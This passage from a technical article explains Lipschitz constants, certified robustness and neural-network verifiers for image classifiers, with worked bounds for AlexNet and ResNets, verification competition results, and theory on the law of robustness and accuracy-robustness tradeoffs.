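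A lower bound can refute a claim that the constant is smaller. It also limits how much robustness any certificate based on the global constant could prove, however tight the upper bound.

### AlexNet, 2013 to 2018

Szegedy and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer in AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet. Their bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three dense ones, which multiply to about 790,000. The bound for the whole network should be larger, because they counted max-pooling as a factor of 1. AlexNet pools three times with overlapping windows, and each pooling step can double the size of a change, so a safe bound is about 6.3 million.

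Scaman and Virmaux estimated AlexNet's Lipschitz constant at 3.62 × 10⁷ with AutoLip and about 5.45 × 10⁶ with the greedy version of SeqLip. Their figures differ from those from 2013 because they used a different set of trained weights. They thought the AutoLip figure was probably well above the true constant, but had no lower bound for AlexNet to compare it with.

*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a lower bound of 1.44 for the convolutional layers, compared with the upper bound of 2,510 quoted earlier. The lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm at 500 ImageNet photographs. Across a million random pairs of photographs, the largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.0073. These figures are for pixel values from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-1 scale used here, each is 255 times larger, so the upper bound is about 640,000, the largest Jacobian norm is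 367 and the largest ratio is 1.9.

The ratio of output change to input change between photographs is about 200 times smaller than the steepest slope because photographs are far apart, while the network is only that steep over very short distances. When the researchers moved a photograph in the direction in which the output changes fastest, the ratio approached the Jacobian norm only for tiny steps.

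Removing the ReLUs and comparing random pairs again raised the largest ratio 12-fold in AlexNet and about 23,000-fold in GoogLeNet. Much of the gap between the product of the norms and the behaviour on photographs therefore comes from units that the ReLUs switch off.

### ResNet50 and a vision transformer

Khromov and Singh found a far wider gap between the upper and lower bounds in ResNet50. The upper bound, the product of the layer norms, was already about 10²⁷ before training. During training the gap grew to about 40 orders of magnitude. Most of it exists because the product is a loose bound in a deep network.

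For the vision transformer they report only lower bounds, because attention has no global constant on unlimited inputs.

### A certificate with a margin of 10

Suppose a network has an upper bound of 10²⁷ and assigns a photograph to its class with a margin of 10, about the same as the ResNet-56 margin quoted earlier. The certified radius is

10 / (√2 × 10²⁷) ≈ 7 × 10⁻²⁷.

Changing one pixel value by one grey level moves the image by 1/255, or 0.0039, which is about 5.5 × 10²³ times the radius. To certify even that change, the margin would have to be about 5.5 × 10²⁴. Two different 8-bit images are at least 1/255 apart, so the certificate, though valid, covers no 8-bit image except the original.

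The result is worse for the trained network. If the largest Jacobian norm of ResNet50 is in the hundreds, like that of ResNet18, and the upper bound is 40 orders of magnitude larger, then the bound is near 10⁴² and the radius is near 10⁻⁴¹.

With a margin of 10, the radius exceeds one grey level in one pixel value only if L is below about 1,800. The lower bound for ResNet18 is a slope of 279 per unit of network input. Standard versions of these networks divide each colour channel by its standard deviation, which is about 0.225 on the 0-to-1 scale, so this slope is about 1,240 per unit of pixel value. The global constant is at least that large, so even its exact value would certify a radius of at most 0.0057 from a margin of 10. That radius allows a change of one and a half grey levels to a single pixel value.

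An upper bound could therefore be dozens of orders of magnitude smaller and still give a global certificate of little use. The slope of 279 comes from the steepest of 1.2 million photographs, so it doesn't prove that ResNet18 is fragile at all of them, but a global certificate applies that worst case to every photograph.

### How training raises the constant

Khromov and Singh tracked the bounds through training on MNIST1D, a small benchmark in which each example is a list of 40 numbers belonging to one of ten classes. For their narrow network, with one hidden layer of 256 units, the lower bound grew by a factor of 63 during training and the upper bound by a factor of 66. In one run, the largest Jacobian norm rose from 0.37 at the start to 1.3 after 1,000 passes through the data, 9.9 after 10,000 and 19.4 after 50,000.

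The increases were smaller in a network with 65,536 hidden units, where the lower bound grew by a factor of 40 and the upper bound by a factor of 10. Even at this width, a fortyfold increase in the steepest slope is hard to reconcile with some theories of very wide networks, which treat training as a small departure from the starting weights.

Part of the growth may come from cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class. With two classes, if the correct one's score is higher by m, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which falls as m grows but never reaches zero. Doubling both scores when m is 5 reduces the loss from 0.0067 to 0.000045, so training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the scores long after the classifier's answers are right.

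Such scaling raises the Lipschitz constant but doesn't change the certified radius, so a 63-fold increase in the constant doesn't mean that the network became 63 times easier to fool. We would need the margins at the same stages of training to know how the radius changed.

Squared error removes this incentive. It is lowest when the correct class scores 1 and every other class scores 0, so a perfect fit has a margin of exactly 1, and inflating the scores further increases the loss. Khromov and Singh found similar growth under squared error, with only slightly lower constants. Their fitted trend implies that, late in training, doubling the number of passes raises the lower bound by about 50%. Inflated scores can't account for this growth. Once the margins have settled near 1, any further rise in the constant shrinks the radius it can certify.

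The constant also depends on the optimiser. Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, led to much higher bounds than plain gradient descent, even when each network had trained to convergence. The weights also moved further under Adam, and Khromov and Singh suggest that this explains the higher bounds. Regularisation lowered the steepest slope of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, both through stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, and through more dropout, which switches off random units during training.

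Larger training sets raised the constant, since the network had more examples to fit. The fitted trend shows its lower bound rising roughly fourfold as the training set grows from 100 to 4,000 MNIST1D examples. Going from two hidden layers to five cut the lower bound about tenfold at random initialization, but raised it about sixfold after training.

The fitted trends imply that over the last third of ResNet50's training, the lower bound rose by about 20% while the upper bound became almost 20 times larger. Anyone who followed only the upper bound would greatly overstate how much the network's behaviour on photographs had changed.

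### Width and label noise

A wider network isn't necessarily steeper, even though it has more weights. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of different widths, measured by the number of channels in the first layer, on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. In one set of runs, the largest Jacobian norm was 148 at width 5, 634 at width 7 and 756 at width 10. It then fell to 172 at width 20 and 106 at width 40.

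The turning point is near the width at which the network has about as many weights as there are training pictures, here between 11 and 12. A much smaller network can't fit every label. One that is just large enough has to bend sharply to pass through all of them, while a larger one can fit them more smoothly. The error on new pictures follows a similar pattern, known as double descent. For dense networks on MNIST1D, however, the upper bound seemed to rise again at the largest widths.

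Khromov and Singh suggest that this built-in smoothing may be one reason why practitioners rarely control the Lipschitz constant explicitly. The smoothing does not replace explicit control when the aim is a proof, because a lower slope on the training pictures does not give a useful upper bound on the constant.

Wrong labels can raise or lower the constant, depending on whether the network is large enough to memorise them. Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained networks of several widths on each version. As long as a network could memorise the wrong labels, adding more of them raised its constant, because it had to give different answers for similar pictures. Once there were too many wrong labels for the network to fit, its constant fell.

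For example, suppose a network must predict +1 or −1 from a single number, but the labels are random. A network too small to memorise them minimises squared error by predicting 0 everywhere, and that function has a Lipschitz constant of 0. Wider networks could memorise more wrong labels before they reached this point, and the widest fitted even random labels with gentler slopes than networks with fewer weights.

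## Whether an ordinary network can be certified as it stands

A certified radius may be tiny because the bound is loose, in which case a better proof method would certify more. But if the network really does change its answer close to the image, no valid method can certify a large radius. The radius alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Finding an adversarial example close to the image confirms the second, because a valid certified radius can't exceed the distance to that example.

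### A limit that no proof can pass

The CIFAR-10 picture from Brau and colleagues is a case of real fragility. ResNet-56's margin there falls from 10.2 to zero within about 0.07, so its average slope over that stretch is

10.2 / 0.07 ≈ 146.

The margin falls by an average of 146 per unit of distance along the way, so at some point it must fall at least that fast. The margin of a network with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most √2 · L per unit of distance. The Lipschitz constant of ResNet-56 is therefore at least 146 / √2, or about 103, even within this small neighbourhood.

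At a distance of 0.07, another class already scores as high as the predicted one, so no sound method can certify a larger radius, whether it uses a crude global bound or an exhaustive search. A change of that length is small, equivalent to changing about 320 of the picture's 3,072 values by one grey level each.

The 1-Lipschitz network in the same comparison predicts the same class out to a distance of at least 0.24. To match this with its margin of 10.2, ResNet-56 would need its average slope towards the nearest boundary to fall from 146 to 42.5 or less. Its scores at nearby points would have to change, which would make it a different function.

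This example involves one picture and one network, but it is unlikely to be an exception, since Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial changes for every image they tried.

### Searching the ReLU states

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image and a perturbation size, and searches for a proof that no perturbation up to that size changes the class. Brau and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns a counterexample whenever one exists. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown". Running a complete verifier repeatedly, halving the range of candidate sizes each time, gives an increasingly accurate estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

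Take the earlier network that computes |x| from the units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and suppose that the first of two classes leads the second by

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1.5 − |x|.

Suppose we ask whether the first class stays ahead for every x between −1 and 1. The verifier searches that range for an x where the lead is zero or less. Once it fixes which units are active, the network is linear, and a standard solver can check whether such an x exists. With only the first unit active, x lies between 0 and 1 and the lead is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. With only the second active, the minimum lead is also 0.5. The other two states occur only at x = 0, where the lead is 1.5. No state contains a counterexample, so the first class stays ahead over the whole range.

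As with the exact Lipschitz constant, the number of states can double with every added unit. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Its algorithm is designed to avoid checking most of the states. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first lets the two violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one by one, with the same operations that the simplex method uses for linear inequalities. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when repairs don't resolve a unit's violation.

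Earlier tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues proved properties of 300-unit networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. But those networks take five inputs, while a classifier for small colour photographs takes thousands.

### Bounds first, then splitting

Computing bounds takes much less computation than search. Interval bound propagation computes a range for every unit, one layer at a time. In the example, both hidden units lie between 0 and 1, so the lead is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. The verifier returns "unknown" because this negative bound neither proves that the lead stays positive nor provides a counterexample. The two units are never both 1, so no input gives a lead of −0.5.

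Linear bound propagation also keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line (z + 1)/2. The two units therefore add up to at most

(x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1,

and the lead is at least 0.5, which is a proof. Replacing each ReLU with the region between straight lines is a convex relaxation. It allows everything the real unit can do and some things it can't. If even this more permissive network has no counterexample, the real one has none. If the permissive network does have one, it may be an artefact, so the method again returns "unknown".

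When the bounds fail to settle a query, branch and bound splits it and bounds each part separately. Splitting the example at x = 0 switches off one unit in each half, and even the interval method then gives a lead of at least 0.5. Enough splits will settle any ReLU query in principle, but each round can double the number of parts.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference in results from an annual contest of verifiers. Of 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, 139 have a proof and 47 have a counterexample. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses an attack and linear bounds but no splitting, proved 54 of the 139. The winner, α,β-CROWN, adds branch and bound and proved all 139, with a limit of about two minutes per query. The networks therefore did satisfy the 85 properties that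 SuperSimple failed to prove, and its bounds were too loose to show it.

A local Lipschitz bound, such as the one from Hein and Andriushchenko, gives a certified radius rather than a yes-or-no answer. It summarizes the network's behavior near the image by its steepest slope there. In the example, the product of the layer norms is 2, which certifies a radius of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 around x = 0. The exact Lipschitz constant is 1, which certifies a radius of 1.5, the true distance to the boundary.

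### Estimates from samples

CLEVER, a robustness score from 2018, estimates a local Lipschitz constant without bounding it. The method draws batches of random points in a ball around the image, computes the slope of the lead at each point, and records the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits a distribution from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to the recorded slopes and uses the fit to estimate the maximum slope in the ball. Dividing the lead at the image by that maximum gives an estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

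The fitted curve can extrapolate a little beyond the steepest sample, but it gives no information about a steep region that no sample hit. If a region fills one ten-millionth of the ball, half a million random points will all miss it about 95% of the time. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, so regions can be far smaller than that. The inner ball with half the radius fills only about 10⁻⁹²⁵ of the volume, so practically every sample lands close to the surface and the slopes near the image are not measured. CLEVER can help compare networks, but its score is not a certified radius because it may underestimate the Lipschitz constant.

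One contest entry, SobolBox, had a similar weakness. It samples a network's outputs, refines the extremes by optimisation, and reports a property as proved if the resulting range contains no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, according to Ladner and colleagues. SobolBox matched the leading tools on all 60 queries about an aircraft-taxiing controller with four inputs. On 21 queries about image generators with five inputs, it received two penalties for incorrect results, while α,β-CROWN received none.

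### What verifiers could handle in 2026

These are results for α,β-CROWN on some of the contest's networks. The sizes of the changes are in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Network | Weights | Largest change per value | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 1 to 15 grey levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
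| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | not stated | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | not stated | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | not stated | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The proportions are not certified accuracies, because the organisers of several benchmarks chose the queries for their difficulty. For the CIFAR-100 networks, they removed pictures that a simple linear bound could certify, and the networks had been trained with that bound. For the transformers, they removed pictures that were easy to certify and pictures with known adversarial examples. These transformers are also tiny, with two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation.

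VGG-16 is a full-size ImageNet classifier, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its queries, which allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 values. Size alone therefore doesn't rule out verification. Within a small enough region, most ReLUs can't change state, so the network is close to linear however many weights it has. But without knowing how large the allowed changes were, we can't tell whether the proofs cover anything a user would care about.

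The traffic-sign networks give the clearest evidence of fragility in the table. The best classify over 95% of German road signs correctly, but no tool proved any of the 45 queries, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36. Another benchmark in the contest used small dense networks for digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 pictures, two-thirds of them trained to be easier to verify. The two leading tools proved 25 of its 180 queries and found counterexamples for 127, so a better proof method could have helped with at most 28.

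Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main part of the contest, the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, had 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN had one. On the transformer benchmark, another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 queries, but so few of those queries are likely to have counterexamples that a false proof would be hard to detect.

### Training a network to be verifiable

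An alternative is to train the network so that bounds that need little computation work on it. Interval bounds suit this well because they are fast and differentiable. Suppose the inputs to a dense layer lie in a box with centre c and half-widths r. After the layer Wx + b, they lie in a box with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is the matrix W with every entry made positive. ReLU replaces any negative end of a range with zero. At the last layer, the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others form a worst-case set of scores. Training on these instead of the ordinary scores pushes the weights towards values that keep the boxes narrow and the correct class ahead.

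In an ordinary network the boxes can grow very quickly. A layer with 1,000 inputs and weights of 0.01 or −0.01 makes every box ten times wider, because the bound adds the absolute values of the weights, so they can't cancel. If we ignore the ReLUs, seven such layers would turn a half-width of 2/255 into about 78,000, and the worst-case scores would be meaningless.

The contest included six convolutional networks trained with a loss that combines interval bounds and adversarial examples. Ladner and colleagues report the results of running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 reached 83.5% accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy against changes of up to 2/255 per value. At 8/255, accuracy was 57.2% and certified accuracy was 35.5%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy was 41.2% and certified accuracy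 was 27.8% at 1/255.

These results are not a controlled comparison with ordinary training, but they differ greatly from those for the traffic-sign networks. These networks are also less accurate than ordinary ones, which classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

Loose bounds remain a problem even here. On the first CIFAR-10 network, the verifier timed out on 6.6% of the pictures, so the network's robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. A wider version had a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%, but the verifier timed out on 14.3% of the pictures, so its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%. The wider network may well be more robust but harder to verify. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, using almost 35 days of computing time.

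### Does it follow that smoothing is needed?

No proof about the original ResNet-56 can certify a radius beyond 0.07 for the picture, so a larger radius requires a different function. The high counterexample counts suggest that the same is true of many ordinary image classifiers at perturbation sizes of practical interest. The ACAS Xu controllers are an exception. They have few inputs, and verifiers settled all the queries about them without changing the networks.

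The network's function must change to be certified, and smoothing is only one way to change it. Others are training with interval bounds and building the network from layers with a known Lipschitz constant. Adversarial training also changes the function, but provides no proof of robustness by itself.

The main argument for smoothing is scale. The six networks above were trained for verification on pictures no larger than 64 by 64, and checking them still took a lot of computation. Randomised smoothing needs only the base classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an image, so its proof doesn't depend on how many layers or weights the classifier has. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so ResNet-56 used on its own would still fail at 0.07. The smoothed classifier may also disagree with the base classifier, even on the unaltered picture.

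## Whether accurate classification requires this sensitivity

A classifier can be both smooth and accurate if images of different classes lie far enough apart. Even then, training may fail to find such a classifier from a limited number of labelled images.

### A smooth classifier for separated classes

Suppose that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. For data like this, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, construct a classifier that makes no errors, even after any perturbation smaller than r. In the terms used here, the score of class i is

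Fᵢ(x) = −(distance from x to the nearest possible image of class i).

1. Moving x by a distance t changes its distance to any class by at most t, by the triangle inequality. Each score therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.
2. An image of class a is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class, so its margin is at least 2r.
3. Moving the image by t lowers the score of a by at most t and raises any other score by at most t. Class a stays ahead as long as 2t is less than 2r, which means t < r.

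The argument works in any norm. Yang and colleagues divide the distances by r, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 1/r and a margin of 2 but does not change the certified radius.

They also measured the ℓ∞ distance between classes in four image collections. These include SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes).

| Dataset | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels | Usual attack size |
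|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures exclude a few very noisy SVHN and Restricted ImageNet images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In CIFAR-10, r is half of 0.212, or 27 grey levels, while researchers usually test robustness with changes of up to 8 levels.

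A Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't restrict the shape of the boundary between classes either. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove that for any two classes with a gap between them, some function with a constant of 1 is positive on one class and negative on the other. One example is the signed distance to the decision boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. No score with a constant of 1 can exceed the distance to its own boundary, so the signed distance gives the largest possible certificate for that boundary.

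In experiments to check that networks can represent such functions, one with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 learned to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a jagged, nearly fractal curve. Another such network memorised random labels for CIFAR-100 with 99.96% accuracy.

### Finding the function from examples

Computing the distance to the nearest possible cat picture would require knowing every possible cat picture. With only training pictures, the construction becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new picture the label of the closest training picture. This rule is robust only if a training picture of the right class is much closer than any picture of another class, which is rare. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) estimate that it would take at least 10³¹ pictures to bring the nearest one to an ℓ2 distance of about 1,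 based on how nearest-neighbour distances shrink as CIFAR-10 grows.

They also prove that, for any number of training examples, they can construct two-class problems that are easy to learn accurately but practically impossible for any method to learn robustly. In the construction for 50,000 examples, each input has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are random signs, +1 or −1, which give about 4.2 million possible combinations. An arbitrary rule assigns a label of +1 or −1 to each combination, and the last coordinate is this label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

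The sign of the last coordinate always gives the right label, but an attacker can erase it with a change of size δ. A robust classifier has to apply the rule to the other 22 signs, which survive any change smaller than 1. Such a classifier exists for every rule and is always correct. However, 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of the combinations of signs and give no information about the labels of the rest. No learning method can therefore have a robust accuracy above about 50.6%, averaged over all rules.

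Each additional sign doubles the number of examples needed. Prach and Lampert show that an exponential number is also enough. If some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ changes of size δ, then 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples in d dimensions give the nearest-neighbour rule 99% robust accuracy against changes half that size. For CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.106 and 3,072 dimensions, that is 37 × 10³⁰⁷² pictures. Real classes have regularities that an arbitrary rule lacks, so learning them should take far fewer examples.

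### The law of robustness

Another argument is that networks become steep because they memorise noise in their training labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a function with p parameters, fitted closely enough to n noisy examples in d dimensions, has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

ε √(nd / p),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The number ε measures how far the fit goes below the noise level. Suppose that the true labels are +1 and −1, and 10% of the recorded ones are flipped at random. The predictor with the lowest expected squared error outputs 0.8 times the true label, and its error is 0.36, the noise level. A function with a training error of 0.26 has ε = 0.1, and it can only get there by memorising some of the flips.

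The theorem also assumes that the parameters have limited size, that the output depends smoothly on them, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function of many variables is almost constant. If f has Lipschitz constant L, then

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−d t² / (2cL²)),

where c is a constant of the distribution. With d = 10,000 and c = L = 1, the chance that f differs from its average by 0.1 or more is at most 4 × 10⁻²². Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere or cube satisfy this condition, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.

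The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are random signs and the function has to match them exactly.

1. Fix one function with constant L before drawing the data. To fit the labels, it must equal 1 at about half of the inputs and −1 at the rest.
2. By isoperimetry, it is close to its average almost everywhere, so it can't take both values often. At least one of them has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
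3. For n independent inputs, the chance that this function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
4. Among N such functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times as large, or exp(log N − nd/L²).
5. A finite grid of parameter settings approximates every network with p parameters. The logarithm of its size is about p, up to logarithmic factors.
6. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless L² is at least about nd/p.

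For an approximate fit, Bubeck and Sellke show that if a function's error is below the noise level, its outputs must correlate with the noise. They bound the probability of this correlation in the same way.

They also show that the order of the bound can't be improved in general. If the inputs are at least 1 apart, a function with a smooth bump at each input, as high as that input's label, fits the data with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. This takes n(d + 1) parameters, about d times as many as are needed just to fit n points.

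### The law applied to ImageNet

For ImageNet, n is 1.28 million and d is 150,528. For ResNet50, p is 25.6 million, so √(nd/p) is about 87. This figure is only an illustration, because it omits ε and the constants.

The constant of 87 also depends on the units. Bubeck and Sellke's condition suits inputs scaled so that the input space has a diameter of about 1. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the space of images has an ℓ2 diameter of √150,528, or 388. A constant of 87 on their scale is therefore 87/388, or 0.22, on the scale used here. With that constant, the input would have to move a distance of at least 4.5 for the output to fall from 1 to 0. By comparison, the slopes measured in ResNet18 limit a global certificate to a radius of 0.0057 at a margin of 10. Even if the figure of 87 is correct, the law explains very little of the sensitivity of ordinary networks.

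Photographs don't fill the space of all images, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing d with a smaller effective dimension. For the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images, they estimate that a robust model would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Networks trained for robustness at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹.

For MNIST, the same reasoning gives an estimate of 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. They compare this with experiments in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. They call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured robustness on new images in the ℓ∞ norm, while the theorem concerns training error and the ℓ2 norm.

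### Weaker assumptions

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the isoperimetry assumption and require only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. The lower bound becomes ε√(n/p), which is smaller by a factor of √d, or 388 for ImageNet. This bound allows a small Lipschitz constant once p is about as large as n. They note that researchers have robustly fitted CIFAR-10 with about a million parameters, far fewer than nd, which is about 150 million for that dataset.

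Wu and colleagues also prove a bound of order εn^(1/d) for any function, however many parameters it has. A bounded region can hold only a limited number of well-separated points, so with enough examples, some with conflicting labels end up close together. For ImageNet, with 150,528 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.0001, so the number of examples hardly affects the bound. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound of the same order from robust generalisation, which compares worst-case errors on training and new data. Its bound for functions with a small worst-case loss also depends on the size of the perturbation.

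*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) keeps the factor √d under several weaker assumptions. The theorems cover distributions with heavier tails, mixtures whose parts satisfy isoperimetry to different degrees, and examples that form a Markov chain, where each input depends on the one before. They also cover functions with K outputs, such as one score per class, but the ℓ2 bound is then smaller by a factor of √K, about 32 for a thousand classes, unless the label noise is independent of the image.

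Peter also gives explicit constants, including 1/512 for a single output. This constant reduces the ImageNet figure from 87 to 0.17 if c = 1, even before including the factor ε and the logarithms. On that scale, any function that takes the values −1 and 1 somewhere in the input space has a Lipschitz constant of at least 2, so the proven bound adds nothing for a network of this size. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, and a sharper proof might give a useful bound.

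### Accuracy without memorising noise

The law applies only to functions that fit their training data below the noise level, and an accurate classifier doesn't have to. In the example with flipped labels, predicting 0.8 times the true label gets every true class right. The expected error of this predictor equals the noise level, so the law puts no lower bound on its Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level would avoid the law's conclusion.

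Ordinary training often continues well past that point. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong, and a large network can memorise them. Khromov and Singh found that networks became steeper as they memorised more wrong labels. This gives a reason to expect ordinary training to produce steep networks, but it doesn't show that every accurate classifier must be steep.

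Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee a smooth network either, because the law gives only a necessary condition. Peter cites Bombari and colleagues (2023), who studied two simplified kinds of network. One kind remained sensitive however many parameters it had, while the other became robust once it had about nd parameters.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

For some data, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with labels of +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Many weak features are normally distributed, each with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 weak features and η = 0.1, the sign of their average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

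An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 2η, here 0.2, makes it look like a feature of the opposite class. Consider a positive example whose strong feature is +1, as it is for 95% of positive examples. After the attack, it looks exactly like an unaltered negative example whose strong feature is wrong. Those are 5% of the negative examples, and an accurate classifier has to label nearly all of them negative. If its overall error rate is δ, it calls at most a share δ/0.05 of them positive, so it gets at most that share of the attacked positive examples right. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most about

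0.95 × δ / 0.05 = 19δ.

Tsipras and colleagues prove the same bound, which means that a classifier with 99% accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% on both measures.

Yang and colleagues reply that real images differ from the constructed example. In that example, the two classes overlap, and the attack is as large as the distance between their means. In the four image datasets, attacks are several times smaller than the measured separation between classes.

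Those measurements support the reply less than they seem to, because random samples in high dimensions tend to be far apart whether or not the underlying classes overlap. If we drew 50,000 examples from the constructed distribution with 1,000 weak features, almost certainly no two would be within an ℓ∞ distance of 2 of each other, ten times the size of the attack. The examples would look well separated even though no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on that distribution.

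Human vision is better evidence that the conflict isn't inherent in photographs. As Prach and Lampert point out, people label these pictures accurately, even after small perturbations. A classifier that is both accurate and robust therefore exists, although knowing this doesn't give us a way to train one.

### What current training methods achieve

Yang and colleagues compared several training methods, using the attack sizes in the table above. TRADES penalises changes in the classifier's output near each training image, and robust self-training combines the losses on original and altered images.

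| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Estimated local constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ordinary | 93.5% | 7.9% | 32,229 |
| Restricted ImageNet, robust self-training | 92.1% | 79.7% | 355 |

The constants are averages of the steepest slopes that a search found near the test images, so they aren't upper bounds. On Restricted ImageNet, the estimate fell by a factor of 90 while accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points, so most of the steepness there was unnecessary for accuracy. Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-10, where the attacks were also six times larger.

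The CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES had an accuracy of 98.9% on its training pictures, or 91.2% under attack. On test pictures, its accuracy under attack was only 48.6%, so the main problem was making the robustness extend to new pictures. Adding dropout raised its test accuracy under attack to 52.3% without reducing its ordinary accuracy.

Prach and Lampert found a similar gap in certified accuracy. They trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 until its certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images was almost perfect, even at an ℓ2 radius of 1, but it did much worse on new images.

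Depending only on the loss function used in training, another architecture reached either 93.2% accuracy with no certified accuracy, or 76.8% accuracy with 61.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. No tested setting did well on both measures. The architecture can therefore represent an accurate classifier, but the loss function determines how much accuracy is traded for larger margins.

Béthune and colleagues explain how this happens with cross-entropy. This loss often multiplies the scores by a factor τ. Suppose a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 separates two classes, and a picture is 0.1 from the boundary. Its score is then at most 0.1. With τ = 1, the loss is at least 0.644, hardly less than the 0.693 for a picture on the boundary. Training can reduce the total loss more by moving the boundary further from the easy pictures, even if this misclassifies some difficult ones. With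 τ = 100, the loss on the same picture can fall to 0.00005, so classifying it correctly reduces the loss much more.

### Fine detail and the amount of data

CIFAR-10 has something like the fragile last coordinate in Prach and Lampert's construction. They split the pictures into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. Removing the first 512 leaves only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reached 85% test accuracy on the rest. With only the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance, accuracy was still 39%, compared with 10% for guessing. A small perturbation can overwrite information this faint, so a robust classifier can't rely on it.

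The first 16 components hold 72% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on them correctly classified at least 99% of the training pictures but only 43% of new ones. When Prach and Lampert combined these 16 components with the faint ones from the 513th onwards, ordinary accuracy was 86% but certified accuracy only 35%. With all the components, they were 94% and 62%. An ordinary network can therefore learn from detail that a robust one has to ignore, which helps explain why robust training needs more examples.

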